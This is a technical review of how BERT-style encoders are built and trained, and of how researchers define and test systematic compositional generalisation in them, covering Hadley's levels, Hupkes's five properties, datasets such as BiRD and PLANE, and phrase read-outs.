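# Systematic compositional generalisation in BERT-style language models: definitions, tests and evidence

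## BERT-style encoders and how they are trained

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It takes in text and returns a list of numbers for each word, which other programs use for search, classification and question answering. BERT and its successors, such as RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and ModernBERT, belong to a family of models called encoders. Linguists and computer scientists have asked whether encoders are capable of systematic compositional generalisation, which means building the meaning of an unfamiliar phrase from the meanings of its words and the way they fit together, and doing so consistently rather than only for some phrases. Most tests of this ability in BERT-style models date from 2020 to 2023, and judging them requires some knowledge of what these models compute and what they are trained to do.

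### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

An encoder first splits its input into tokens, the units it reads. A common word is one token, while a rarer word splits into several subwords. BERT, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". How often words split varies by language. In a count over about 16 million words of text for the Turkish encoder *MoganBert-TR* (2026), 41% of word occurrences and 95% of distinct words split into two or more pieces. A two-word phrase in a test may therefore reach the model as three or five tokens, and the tester has to decide how to put the pieces back together.

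Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in base-sized BERT. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) forms this vector by adding three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. At this stage, the token vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

The layers change that. BERT-base has twelve, stacked so that each takes the previous one's vectors as its input, and the main operation in each is attention. From every token's vector the layer computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it multiplies the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$ in the text, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

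$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. Each layer of BERT-base runs this attention computation twelve times in parallel, with different learned weights, and passes the combined result through a small feed-forward network. If "river" gets a large attention weight in the update of "bank", the new vector for "bank" moves towards the waterside sense. The vector for "river" changes in the same step.

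The weighted average in attention does not depend on word order, which enters the model through the position vectors. For example, "house boat" and "boat house" have the same two token vectors, so the model can tell the boat from the building only by using the words' positions.

The encoder outputs one vector per token per layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call these contextual embeddings in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, because the same word gets a different vector in each sentence. No single vector corresponds to a phrase. BERT places a special token named CLS (for "classification", usually printed as [CLS]) in front of every input, and classifiers commonly use its last-layer vector to represent the whole text. But Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model has been trained further on a task. The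 usual alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens.

The choice of read-out, the vector or average of vectors that stands for a phrase or sentence, affects results. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained probes, small classifiers that try to extract a given piece of information from a model's vectors, on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Probes generally did better with averaged token vectors than with the CLS vector. A two-word phrase on its own gives 52 vectors in BERT-base if neither word splits, because CLS and a separator bring it to four tokens, each with an input vector and twelve layer outputs. "BERT's representation of the phrase" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester specifies the read-out.

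### Filling in a blank

Encoders learn by masked language modelling, a fill-in-the-blank exercise on ordinary text that needs no human labels. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random. Of these, 80% gave way to a mask symbol and 10% to a random token from the vocabulary, while the last 10% stayed as they were. "My dog is hairy" could thus turn into "my dog is ___" or "my dog is apple", or remain intact, and in all three cases the model had to predict "hairy". The unmasked fifth has a purpose. People who use the model later never feed it the mask symbol, and since any ordinary-looking token might be one of the picked ones, the model has to maintain a usable vector for every token. With $M$ for the set of picked tokens and $h_i$ for the last-layer vector at position $i$, the quantity that training drives down is

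$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log P(x_i \mid h_i),$$

the average penalty for giving the original token $x_i$ a low probability.

The page *BERT base model (cased)* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows BERT's predictions for the blank in "Hello I'm a ___ model". BERT gives "fashion" a probability of 9.0%, "new" 6.3%, "male" 6.2%, "professional" 4.4% and "super" 3.3%. These five words account for 29% of the probability, and the rest is spread over thousands of other tokens. If the original word were "fashion", the penalty would be $-\ln 0.090$, or about 2.4. For "super", it would be about 3.4.

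The encoder could rank "fashion" first in two ways. It might combine information from across the sentence. "I'm" implies that the speaker is a person, a person who is a model poses for a living, the gap between "a" and "model" calls for a modifier, and fashion is the relevant trade. Or the encoder might make little use of the sentence. "Fashion model" is a stock pair, and training on enough text containing it could make "model" sufficient to predict "fashion". The second-place prediction, "new", looks to me more like a stored pair, since "new model" mostly describes cars and machines and few people introduce themselves that way. "Male" and "professional" fit either explanation.

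In a second example, by contrast, BERT does not reproduce a famous sentence. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports BERT's predictions for "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ___", a line from the film *Casablanca* that ends in "friendship". BERT gives high probability to two words, "day" and "life", followed by a long tail that includes "future", "story" and "world". It could still be reproducing something shorter, because "beautiful day" and "beautiful life" are common pairs too. The training loss depends only on the probability BERT gives the correct token, not on how it arrived at that probability.

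### Four models and their training

BERT had a second training task, next-sentence prediction, in which the model classified whether the second segment of an input followed the first in the original text, as it did half the time, or came from elsewhere. Devlin and colleagues found that removing this task lowered performance, most of all on matching questions to sentences that answer them, where accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9%. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, could not reproduce the benefit. Their models did as well or slightly better without the task, and they suspect that the earlier comparison may have removed it while keeping its input format. RoBERTa is therefore trained only to predict masked words, with new random masks each time it sees a passage and ten times as much text as BERT.

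*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the task is weak because a random second segment usually has a different topic, so a model can spot it without working out whether one passage follows from the other. ALBERT instead uses sentence-order prediction, in which the two segments are always neighbours and the model must detect whether their order has been swapped. A model trained on BERT's task scored at chance on the new task. Two other differences from BERT matter for phrases. All of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so the model applies the same operation twelve times. Its masks also cover up to three whole words at once, such as "White House correspondents", which gives the model practice in restoring entire phrases and perhaps in storing them.

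Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, which has half of BERT's layers, largely to imitate BERT. Alongside the ordinary masked-word task, it learned to match BERT's whole probability distribution over the vocabulary and to keep its vectors pointing in similar directions to BERT's. Dropping the masked-word task lowered its score on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, by only 0.31 points, while dropping the imitation of BERT's predictions lowered it by 2.96. If BERT's predictions rest on stored word pairs, DistilBERT's training encouraged it to learn them too.

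| Model (base size) | Layers and parameters | Pretraining text | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12 layers, 110 million | Books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words (16 GB) | Masked words; next-sentence prediction |
| RoBERTa | 12 layers, about 125 million | The same plus news, web pages and stories (over 160 GB) | Masked words |
| ALBERT | 12 layers with shared weights, 12 million | The same as BERT | Masked spans of one to three words; sentence order |
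| DistilBERT | 6 layers, 66 million | The same as BERT | Imitation of BERT; masked words |

### Encoders beside text generators

The GPT models and most chat systems are decoders, which produce text one token at a time and are trained to predict the next one. Attention in a decoder runs only to the left, so its vector for "fashion" in "fashion model" cannot take "model" into account. An encoder, by contrast, uses each word to update the other's vector at every layer. Two-way attention rules out next-word training, because the model would already have access to the answer, so encoders are trained to fill in blanks instead. To measure how much the right-hand context helps, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT on the same data. It scored 77.5% on recognising paraphrases, against 86.5% for the two-way model trained without next-sentence prediction.

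The division between the two families is becoming less strict. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) turns a pretrained masked model into a text generator. Some developers now also mix the training tasks. *MoganBert-TR* starts with next-word prediction and then switches to predicting masked words, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) adds a period of next-word training when pretraining existing encoders further.

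*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes ModernBERT, a newer encoder than those in the table. It accepts 8,192 tokens where BERT accepts 512, and two of every three layers restrict attention to a 128-token window. Its developers masked 30% of tokens, dropped next-sentence prediction and trained on 2 trillion tokens, several hundred times as much text as BERT. This much training text makes it much harder to find an ordinary English phrase that the model has never processed.

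Park, Lee and Kang (*UltraBERT*, October 2026) trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. Scores on classification, question answering and retrieval stopped rising after 1 to 2 trillion, although the models kept getting better at predicting masked words. They also found that masking few tokens favours classification and masking half of them favours retrieval, so UltraBERT trains on a mixture of 5% and 50% masking. Its benchmarks do not measure composition separately from other abilities.

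In 2026, people use encoders mostly to score or sort large amounts of text cheaply. Park and colleagues list document retrieval for chat systems, quality filtering of pretraining data, and reward models for reinforcement learning. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes encoder classifiers that detect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in a chat system's input. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that teams who replace a RoBERTa classifier with a prompted frontier model often lose accuracy as well as speed. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face on 9 July 2026 was a small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255 million downloads. That figure counts file retrievals, many of them presumably automatic, so it is only a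 rough guide to use.

### Frozen and fine-tuned models

Nearly all of these applications add a second stage of training. In fine-tuning, a developer adds a small output layer to the pretrained encoder and trains on labelled examples, usually updating all the encoder's weights. The alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only a model that takes its vectors as input. The two methods can perform similarly. On finding names in news text, Devlin and colleagues got an F1 score (which balances missed names against false ones) of 96.4 from a fine-tuned BERT-base and 96.1 from a frozen one when they joined the vectors from its top four layers. Using only the last layer gave 94.9.

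Tests on a pretrained encoder's frozen vectors measure what it learned in pretraining, while tests after fine-tuning also measure what it learned from the labelled examples. Fine-tuning can also remove information. Mosbach and colleagues found that the apparent sensitivity to word order of the same pretrained BERT model changed with the fine-tuning task and the read-out. They probed its vectors for whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. After fine-tuning on grammaticality judgements, probing accuracy in the upper layers rose by 4.7 points when they used the CLS vector, but by only 1.5 when they averaged all tokens. After fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, it fell by 4.6 points with the CLS vector and 3.2 with the average.

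A high score on a language task does not show whether a BERT-style model works out the meaning of a new combination of familiar words or falls back on the separate words and on combinations stored from its training text. Pavlick (2021), in the review *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, calls it debatable whether models of this kind succeed because they learn good linguistic representations or because they have more capacity to memorise which words occur together. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, add that because the model has a vector for every token, it is unclear whether, how and at what points it combines word meanings into phrase meanings.

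## Defining systematic compositionality before testing for it

Researchers who disagree about whether BERT composes meanings often define composition differently. Their definitions differ mainly in how much a test item can overlap with the training data and still count as new, and in whether correct answers are enough or the model's internal vectors matter too.

### The principle of compositionality

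The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the usual form of the principle of compositionality, which is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. Someone who knows "brown" and "cow", and how English adjectives combine with nouns, can work out what "brown cow" means. If two expressions have the same structure and their matching words are synonyms, the expressions must therefore be synonyms too.

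Formal semanticists express the principle as a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, from syntax to semantics. Syntax has operations that build expressions, such as placing a modifier before a noun, and semantics has operations that build meanings. Write $\mu$ for the function that assigns meanings, $F$ for a syntactic operation and $G$ for its semantic partner. Then for any two expressions that $F$ can combine,

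$$\mu(F(e_1, e_2)) = G(\mu(e_1), \mu(e_2)).$$

Building the phrase and then looking up its meaning gives the same result as looking up the word meanings and then combining them. The same $G$ must work for every phrase that $F$ builds. For an adjective and a noun, $G$ can often be set intersection, since the brown cows are the things that are both brown and cows. For two nouns, $G$ has to treat its arguments differently, because a house boat is a boat and a boat house is a house. If $G$ added the two meanings, both phrases would have the same meaning.

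The equation works for anything one might call a meaning. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, James Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) note that compositionality has no single accepted definition, and give one in terms of truth values. Their definition suits sentences, but "house boat" is neither true nor false, so testing phrases requires some other stand-in for meaning, such as human similarity ratings. The choice of parts is also open. In *Compositionality*, Nefdt and Potts (2024) point out that "sleeps" could be one part or two ("sleep" plus present tense), and that "a lot of" could be a single unit.

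With both choices open, the principle excludes nothing. Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that any assignment of meanings $m$, however arbitrary, can be re-encoded as a compositional one. The new meaning $\mu(s)$ of a string $s$ is a function that satisfies two equations:

$$\mu(s \cdot t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)), \qquad \mu(s)(s) = m(s).$$

In the equation on the left, applying the new meaning of "kick" to the new meaning of whatever follows gives the new meaning of the whole string. The equation on the right recovers the old meaning. In effect, $\mu$("kick") is a lookup table with an entry for every possible continuation, and the entry for "the bucket" doesn't need to have anything in common with the entry for "the ball". Zadrozny adds that the trick works equally well if the parts are letters.

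Critics have replied that the entries in such a table may not be meanings at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the objection, a person could know what each expression "means" under $\mu$ without knowing what any of them means. That seems right for a theory of English, but it helps little in testing an encoder. BERT's vector for a phrase is always a fixed function of the input tokens and their positions. The same would be true of an encoder that had stored a separate, unrelated vector for every phrase in its training text, so the bare principle cannot distinguish composition from storage.

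*Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* (2000), a follow-up to Zadrozny's proof, proposes repairing the principle by taking the simplest encoding that obeys it as the compositional semantics. Compositionality then comes in degrees. One rule for "brown" that covers cows, dogs and shoes gives a shorter description than three separate entries. Measuring the length of such a description inside a network of BERT's size is difficult, and most tests of neural models rely on a different constraint, systematicity.

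### Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity

The term "systematic" in this sense comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple connected units. BERT is a distant descendant of those networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

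They attribute the absence of gaps to structure. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and "loves" is a verb that takes two noun phrases, a speaker who has mastered the pattern knows all of its instances. Systematicity in this sense is a property of syntax. Vocabulary, by contrast, does resemble a phrase book, since a speaker can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer".

Structure alone does not explain why the two sentences are related in meaning, so Fodor and Pylyshyn add a version of the principle of compositionality: a word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs. For example, the inference from "is a brown cow" to "is brown" would fail if "brown" meant brown in front of a noun and dead after "is". They then extend the argument to thought. If the ability to think that John loves the girl always comes with the ability to think that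 the girl loves John, then the mental representations of both thoughts must be made of the same parts. A network without such parts could have any pattern of gaps in what it could think, so they conclude that the mind is not a network of that kind.

The last step of the argument, from systematic abilities to compositional representations, is weak. Nefdt and Potts say that compositionality could explain systematicity but does not follow from the observations. *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* (2000) goes further and argues that a theory can systematically connect the meaning of a whole with the meanings of its parts without being compositional.

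Explicit rules and symbols don't guarantee perfect behaviour either. In *Getting real about systematicity*, Frank trained a recurrent neural network and a rule-based probabilistic grammar on the same 702,412 sentences of written English. An ideally systematic model would handle every new sentence and fail as soon as the words were out of order. Neither model did this, though the grammar came slightly closer, and their predictions correlated at about 0.9 even on badly scrambled sentences. Requiring a perfect score from BERT would therefore set a higher standard than a symbolic system met on natural text.

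### Hadley's three levels, with an example

A test for systematicity needs sentences that are new to the model, and sentences can be new in different ways. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguished weak, quasi- and strong systematicity according to how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences. A 1994 article made the scheme better known. It is easiest to see with a training corpus of five sentences:

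- John loves Mary.
- Mary loves Sue.
- Sue loves John.
- John loves Ann.
- John knows that Mary loves Sue.

John, Mary and Sue each appear both as the one who loves and as the one who is loved, but Ann appears only after the verb.

| Level | Test sentence | Why it is new |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Mary loves John. | Both words have occupied these positions, but never together. |
| Quasi | John knows that Sue loves Mary. | Simple sentences have Sue as subject and Mary as object, but no embedded clause does. |
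| Strong | Ann loves John. | Ann has never been the subject of any clause. |
| Strong, with embedding | John knows that Ann loves Mary. | The same, inside an embedded clause. |

The 1992 definition of strong systematicity requires only simple sentences. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, use the 1994 version, which they describe as including embedded clauses, so the table has two items for strong systematicity.

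A test must also ask about the parts of a sentence's meaning that depend on its structure. A model that ignores word order cannot distinguish "Mary loves John" from the training sentence "John loves Mary". It can still correctly confirm that the new sentence is about love between Mary and John, but it cannot reliably identify who loves whom.

A model can pass the weak test with the representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. In a footnote they criticise a network design that has one feature for John-as-agent and an unrelated one for John-as-patient. Such a network would learn Mary-as-agent and John-as-patient from the five training sentences, which is all it needs for "Mary loves John". It would fail on "Ann loves John", because Ann is never the agent in the training sentences and nothing in the network links Ann-as-patient to Ann-as-agent.

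The levels also require different amounts of training. With 100 names there are 10,000 sentences of the form "X loves Y", and a phrase-book learner needs to see all of them. A weakly systematic learner needs to see each name once in each position, which takes as few as 100 sentences. A strongly systematic learner needs to see each name only once, in either position, so 50 sentences are enough, plus a few to teach the pattern.

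Random splits of a dataset nearly always test weak systematicity. Hadley's main example was a network by St. John and McClelland that interpreted 97% of 250 unseen sentences correctly after training on the other 1,750 sentences of a small artificial language. The language had ten nouns and ten verbs, so any given noun filled a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A noun would have been missing from that position in training only if all 200 had landed by chance among the 250 test items. Hadley concluded that the network had shown only weak systematicity.

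People can use a new word in grammatical positions where they have never heard it. Hadley imagines a child at the zoo who hears "look at the otter" and "this is an otter", and soon says "this otter is chasing the other one", though she has never heard the word used as a subject. To match her, a model has to infer from one or two examples that "otter" is a noun and then treat it like any other noun.

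### Hupkes and colleagues' five properties

In *Compositionality Decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2020) treated systematicity as one of five properties that people mean when they call a system compositional. They designed a test for each property and ran the tests on three kinds of neural network, trained from scratch on an invented language of string-editing commands.

Their systematicity test leaves certain pairs of words out of training, though each word appears there in other combinations. Vegner and colleagues classify this test at Hadley's weak level. For productivity, models are trained on commands with up to eight operations and tested on longer ones, with nine or more. The substitutivity test replaces a word with a synonym and checks whether the output stays the same. In the easy version, the synonyms occur equally often and in similar contexts, while in the harder version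 one synonym occurs only in very short commands.

Localism means that a phrase's meaning depends on its own parts and not on the larger expression around it. To test it, the researchers compare a model's answer to a long command with its answer when it has to work out the inner commands separately first. To test for overgeneralisation, they gave a few combinations meanings that break the rules and checked whether the model applied the rules to them anyway during training. Such a mistake, like a child's "goed", is evidence that the learner has a rule.

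A model can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. The Transformer, BERT's type of network, got 92% of ordinary test items right, but only 72% on the systematicity test and 50% on the productivity test.

Three of the five tests cannot be run on an encoder that is already trained, because they require control over the training text to withhold pairs, cap length or plant exceptions. Substitutivity requires only a list of synonyms, so a tester can compare BERT's vectors for "buy a car" and "purchase a car". Localism is awkward to test because BERT's vectors are contextual by design, which would make the model fail a strict test.

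### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Hadley's levels all describe what a system does with new sentences, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about the structure of mental representations. Vegner and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about neural networks comes from treating evidence for systematic behaviour as evidence for systematic representations.

They borrow a warning from animal psychology. Researchers had tested whether animals grasp the relation "same" by showing them, for instance, two red shapes and letting them choose between two blue shapes and a mixed pair. Later experiments found that some animals could solve such tasks by responding to the amount of variety in a set, without any notion of sameness.

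In one of the three situations that Vegner and colleagues distinguish, a model behaves systematically on a test that does not require systematicity, so we cannot infer anything about its representations. For example, a model may complete "fashion model" correctly because it has stored the phrase as a unit.

In another case, the model behaves systematically on a test that requires systematic behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues think this inference needs to be confirmed by mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. A model that passed without systematic representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and Vegner and colleagues would count it as a theoretical breakthrough.

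A model that fails a valid test may have no systematic representations, or it may have them and not use them. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), whose work Vegner and colleagues summarise, trained a Transformer on a task built from recombinable hidden variables. They could read the correct variables from the network's activations, but the network still failed on new kinds of problem until they added a component that fed those variables back in. So a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

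Many tests of encoders compare phrase vectors, which provides something between the two kinds of evidence. These tests use internal vectors but usually measure only how close together they are. Two vectors can be suitably close without containing the word meanings as reusable parts.

Nefdt and Potts report a similar distinction for people. In process compositionality, a person computes the meaning from the parts, while in outcome compositionality, their use of language only looks as if they had. "Better late than never" has a compositional analysis, but most speakers have probably memorised it. Nefdt and Potts think that large language models sometimes reach process compositionality, but Vegner and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

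### Judging a model by its parts

McCurdy and colleagues (2024) defined compositional behaviour in a way that needs no information about training, and asked researchers in natural language processing how far they agreed with the definition. As Vegner and colleagues report it, a model behaves compositionally if it tends to get a whole input right when it gets the parts right, where people decide what the parts are. For example, if a model handles "law" and "school" correctly, the tester checks whether it also handles "law school".

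The definition is attractive because anyone can apply it to any model. Vegner and colleagues object that it makes systematicity impossible to determine, because the tester does not know in which contexts the parts appeared in the model's training data. This objection matters most for positive results, since a model that gets "law", "school" and "law school" right may have stored all three. Negative results are easier to interpret, because a model that gets both words right but an ordinary phrase made from them wrong is not composing that phrase, whatever its training text contained.

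### Novelty in a model that has read billions of words

Hadley defines each level relative to the training corpus, which is enormous for a pretrained encoder. To show strong systematicity with "otter", a tester would need to know that the word never appeared as a subject in BERT's pretraining text, but it surely did, many times. Even the weak level requires a pair of words that never occurred together, and a tester can rarely be certain of that.

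Fine-tuning does not solve the problem. Suppose a tester fine-tunes BERT on the five-sentence corpus and then tests it on "Ann loves John". This is a strong test relative to those five sentences, but BERT has seen "Ann" as a subject thousands of times in pretraining and may have seen that exact sentence. The test would be much harder for the same model trained from scratch on the five sentences. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematic behaviour to models they have trained themselves.

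Testers of pretrained models can partly address this problem by, for example, using invented words or searching the pretraining text where it is public. Either method can show that a particular combination is new. It is harder to show that the parts appeared only in certain positions in BERT's pretraining text, as the strong level requires.

### Idioms, context and tolerable exceptions

A model may also miss a phrase's literal meaning because the phrase is not ordinarily used literally. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that natural languages are only partly compositional and said that nobody knows to what extent. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket". They argued that idioms support the rule because the breakdown is confined to the idiom, which has no systematic connection even with "kicked over the bucket".

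They were less willing to concede that ordinary words change meaning with context. "Chicken" means an animal in "feed the chicken" and food in "chicken to eat", but they took it to be one word with two meanings and argued that context only selects between them. If "feed the" could create an animal meaning, "feed the veal" would be normal English. They also argued that "good" has a single meaning in "good book" and "good fight", roughly "answers to the relevant interest in". They tested this with the made-up noun "flurg". We can know that a good flurg is one that answers to the relevant interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is.

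The philosopher John Searle observed that cutting grass is quite a different activity from cutting a cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example counts against compositionality only if "cut" means the same thing in both uses and the meaning of the whole still differs. If the meaning of "cut" also shifts, the meaning of the whole can still depend on the meanings of its parts.

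This matters for encoders because BERT gives "cut" a different vector in every sentence. Paul Smolensky, Fodor and Pylyshyn's opponent, had welcomed such variation, saying that a network's representation of "coffee" should differ between "can with coffee" and "man with coffee", with a family resemblance among the versions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something merely similar in each premise, they saw no reason why the conclusion should follow. Varying vectors are therefore not a failure in themselves, but they become one if the variation changes what the inference depends on.

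Some phrases are only partly compositional, falling between "brown cow" and "kicked the bucket". Nefdt and Potts mention "pull strings", an idiom in which one part can still be modified, as in "pull legal strings". Noun pairs are another example. Speakers can tell from the structure of "house boat" that it is a boat, but they need general knowledge or previous experience of the phrase to know whether people live on it or use it to carry houses. Construction grammarians, who analyse language as a stock of partly fixed patterns such as "X takes Y for granted", suspect that such cases are central to language and that fully compositional ones are marginal.

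Neither Fodor and Pylyshyn nor their critics specify what percentage of exceptions a system can have and still count as systematic. Westerståhl, in *On the Compositionality of Idioms*, argues that one should ask whether a whole semantics is compositional, not a single phrase. On that view, an idiom can enter the language as a new item with its own meaning. A systematic system cannot have gaps that lack such an explanation. A model that fails on "kicked the bucket" has missed a vocabulary item, whereas one that handles "brown cow" and "brown dog" but fails on "brown horse" has the kind of gap that comes from learning a language from a phrase book.

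To separate idioms from failures of composition, a tester has to use human judgements to decide which phrases are idioms before seeing the model's results. Otherwise every failure can be dismissed as an exception, and the claim that the model is systematic becomes as empty as the bare principle of compositionality. Idioms can also serve as evidence if the tester scores them separately. In the invented language of Hupkes and colleagues, the networks overgeneralised the rule when exceptions made up less than 0.5% of a command's occurrences, but hardly did so once the share reached 0.5%. A literal reading of a rare idiom may therefore be a sign of composition, although it would count as an error in a test of English comprehension.

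## Choosing what to test: phrases or whole sentences

Tests of BERT-style models mainly use either phrases or whole sentences. Phrase tests compare short expressions, usually of two words, such as "law school" and "school law". Sentence tests compare whole sentences, such as "John loves Ann" and "Ann loves John". The same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, and its score also depends on the input, the controls, the read-out and the scoring method. Two studies of "composition in BERT" may therefore have measured quite different things.

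### The same words in a phrase and in a sentence

*Towards Equipping Transformer with the Ability of Systematic Compositionality* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses "water body" and "body water" as an illustration. A water body is a lake or a river, while body water is the fluid inside an animal. People rated the similarity of the two phrases at 0.381 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ChatGPT rated it at 0.7. The phrases contain the same words, so the difference in meaning must come from how the words combine. As with "house boat", word order identifies the head, the noun that names the kind of thing, but it does not show how the two nouns are related, for example that a water body consists of water while body water is found inside a body.

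The same two nouns can also appear in the sentences "The water entered the body" and "The body entered the water". The verb states the relation, and word order determines which thing enters the other. That rule holds for nearly every English sentence of this form, so applying it requires no special knowledge of water or bodies.

A third pair, "The report mentioned the water body" and "The report mentioned the body water", is easy to mistake for a sentence test. Both are sentences, but they differ only in the final phrase, so comparing them is a phrase test.

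### Inputs and controls

A bare phrase is the simplest input, but a two-word text is unusual for these models, so Yu and Ettinger tested phrases both alone and inside Wikipedia sentences. For each pair, they found a sentence containing the first phrase and replaced that phrase with the second, which kept the surrounding words and the position constant. The second phrase can fit badly, as "body water" would in a sentence about a polluted lake. They accept this because a phrase with a similar meaning would fit better, so a clash should, if anything, help the model. A higher score in context may therefore partly reflect the clash instead of better composition.

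The most important control in phrase tests is for word overlap. BiRD, a dataset of human similarity ratings, has 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases, including 410 "AB-BA" pairs, in which both phrases contain the same words in opposite order. Since every AB-BA pair shares all its words, a model can't use overlap to tell similar pairs from dissimilar ones. PPDB, a large database of paraphrases, has too few such pairs to train a classifier, so Yu and Ettinger selected pairs that share exactly half their words. For example, "communication infrastructure" is paired with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase. This is a weaker control, since a model could solve the example by comparing "communication" with "telecommunications" and ignoring "infrastructure".

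Words are harder to control in sentences than in phrases. The five words of "The water entered the body" have 60 distinct orders, of which only two are ordinary English sentences. In *Analyzing and Improving Compositionality in Neural Language Models*, Yu (2021) suggests generating sentences from templates, as Ettinger and colleagues did in 2018. One of their tasks is to decide whether a given noun is the agent of a given verb when both occur in the sentence. In another, each sentence has two verbs and one negation, and the task is to decide whether the negation applies to a given verb, so the presence of "not" doesn't give the answer. Yu tried the tasks on a recurrent network that builds sentences along parse trees. A classifier trained on the network's best vectors was 90% accurate at detecting whether a verb was present, but only 60% accurate on the agent task, where guessing gives 50%.

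Other tests keep the inference pattern constant and change the adjective. *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment* (Bertolini, Weeds and Weir) introduces PLANE, a benchmark with three inference patterns. All three are valid for "red car": a red car is a car, a red car is a vehicle, and a red car is a red vehicle. For "small elephant", the first two are valid but the third is not, because a small elephant is not a small animal.

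Tests of held-out combinations control the training data instead. *SETI* (2023) trains models on simple inferences and some combinations of them, then tests the models on other combinations. CFQ, which Keysers and colleagues introduced in 2019, requires a model to turn questions into database queries. Its training and test sets have similar proportions of individual words and grammatical rules but different combinations of them.

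| Dataset | Unit | What the tester holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| BiRD | Two-word phrases | Nothing in the full set; both words in the AB-BA pairs |
| PPDB | Short phrases | Nothing in the full set; the share of common words (50%) in the controlled version |
| PLANE | Adjective-noun phrases | The three inference patterns |
| PAWS | Pairs of sentences | Nearly all the words, while their order changes |
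| SETI | Pairs of sentences | The simple inferences, while their combinations change |
| CFQ | Questions with database queries | The mix of words and rules, while their combinations change |

### Five read-outs

Suppose the input has tokens numbered 0 to $k$, the phrase occupies tokens $a$ to $b$, and $e_x$ is the vector of token $x$ at some layer. For "water body" on its own, BERT's tokens are CLS, "water", "body" and the separator SEP, so $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $k = 3$. Yu and Ettinger compare five read-outs at every layer:

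| Read-out | Formula | For "water body" alone |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | $e_0$ | The CLS vector |
| Final word | $e_b$ | The vector of "body" |
| Phrase average | $\frac{1}{b-a+1}\sum_{x=a}^{b} e_x$ | The average of "water" and "body" |
| Average of all tokens | $\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{x=0}^{k} e_x$ | The average of all four tokens |
| Separator | $e_k$ | The SEP vector |

The final word represents the head, because the model might gather the phrase's meaning there. In an AB-BA pair such as "water body" and "body water", the final words are "body" and "water", so their vectors will differ even if the model has not combined the words in each phrase. The phrase average covers the same words on both sides, so any difference must come from their order.

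BERT's next-sentence task trains the CLS vector, but RoBERTa has no such task. Mosbach and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the two clauses of a sentence had been swapped. RoBERTa did much worse than BERT and ALBERT when the probes used the CLS vector, but best when they used the average of all tokens. BERT's separator token, which ends the sentence, is a less obvious choice, but the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites evidence that it carries information about verb tense and noun number.

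Some researchers represent a phrase by joining its first and last vectors end to end, or by taking the largest value in each dimension. Yu left these methods out because they make it harder to trace the result back to individual words.

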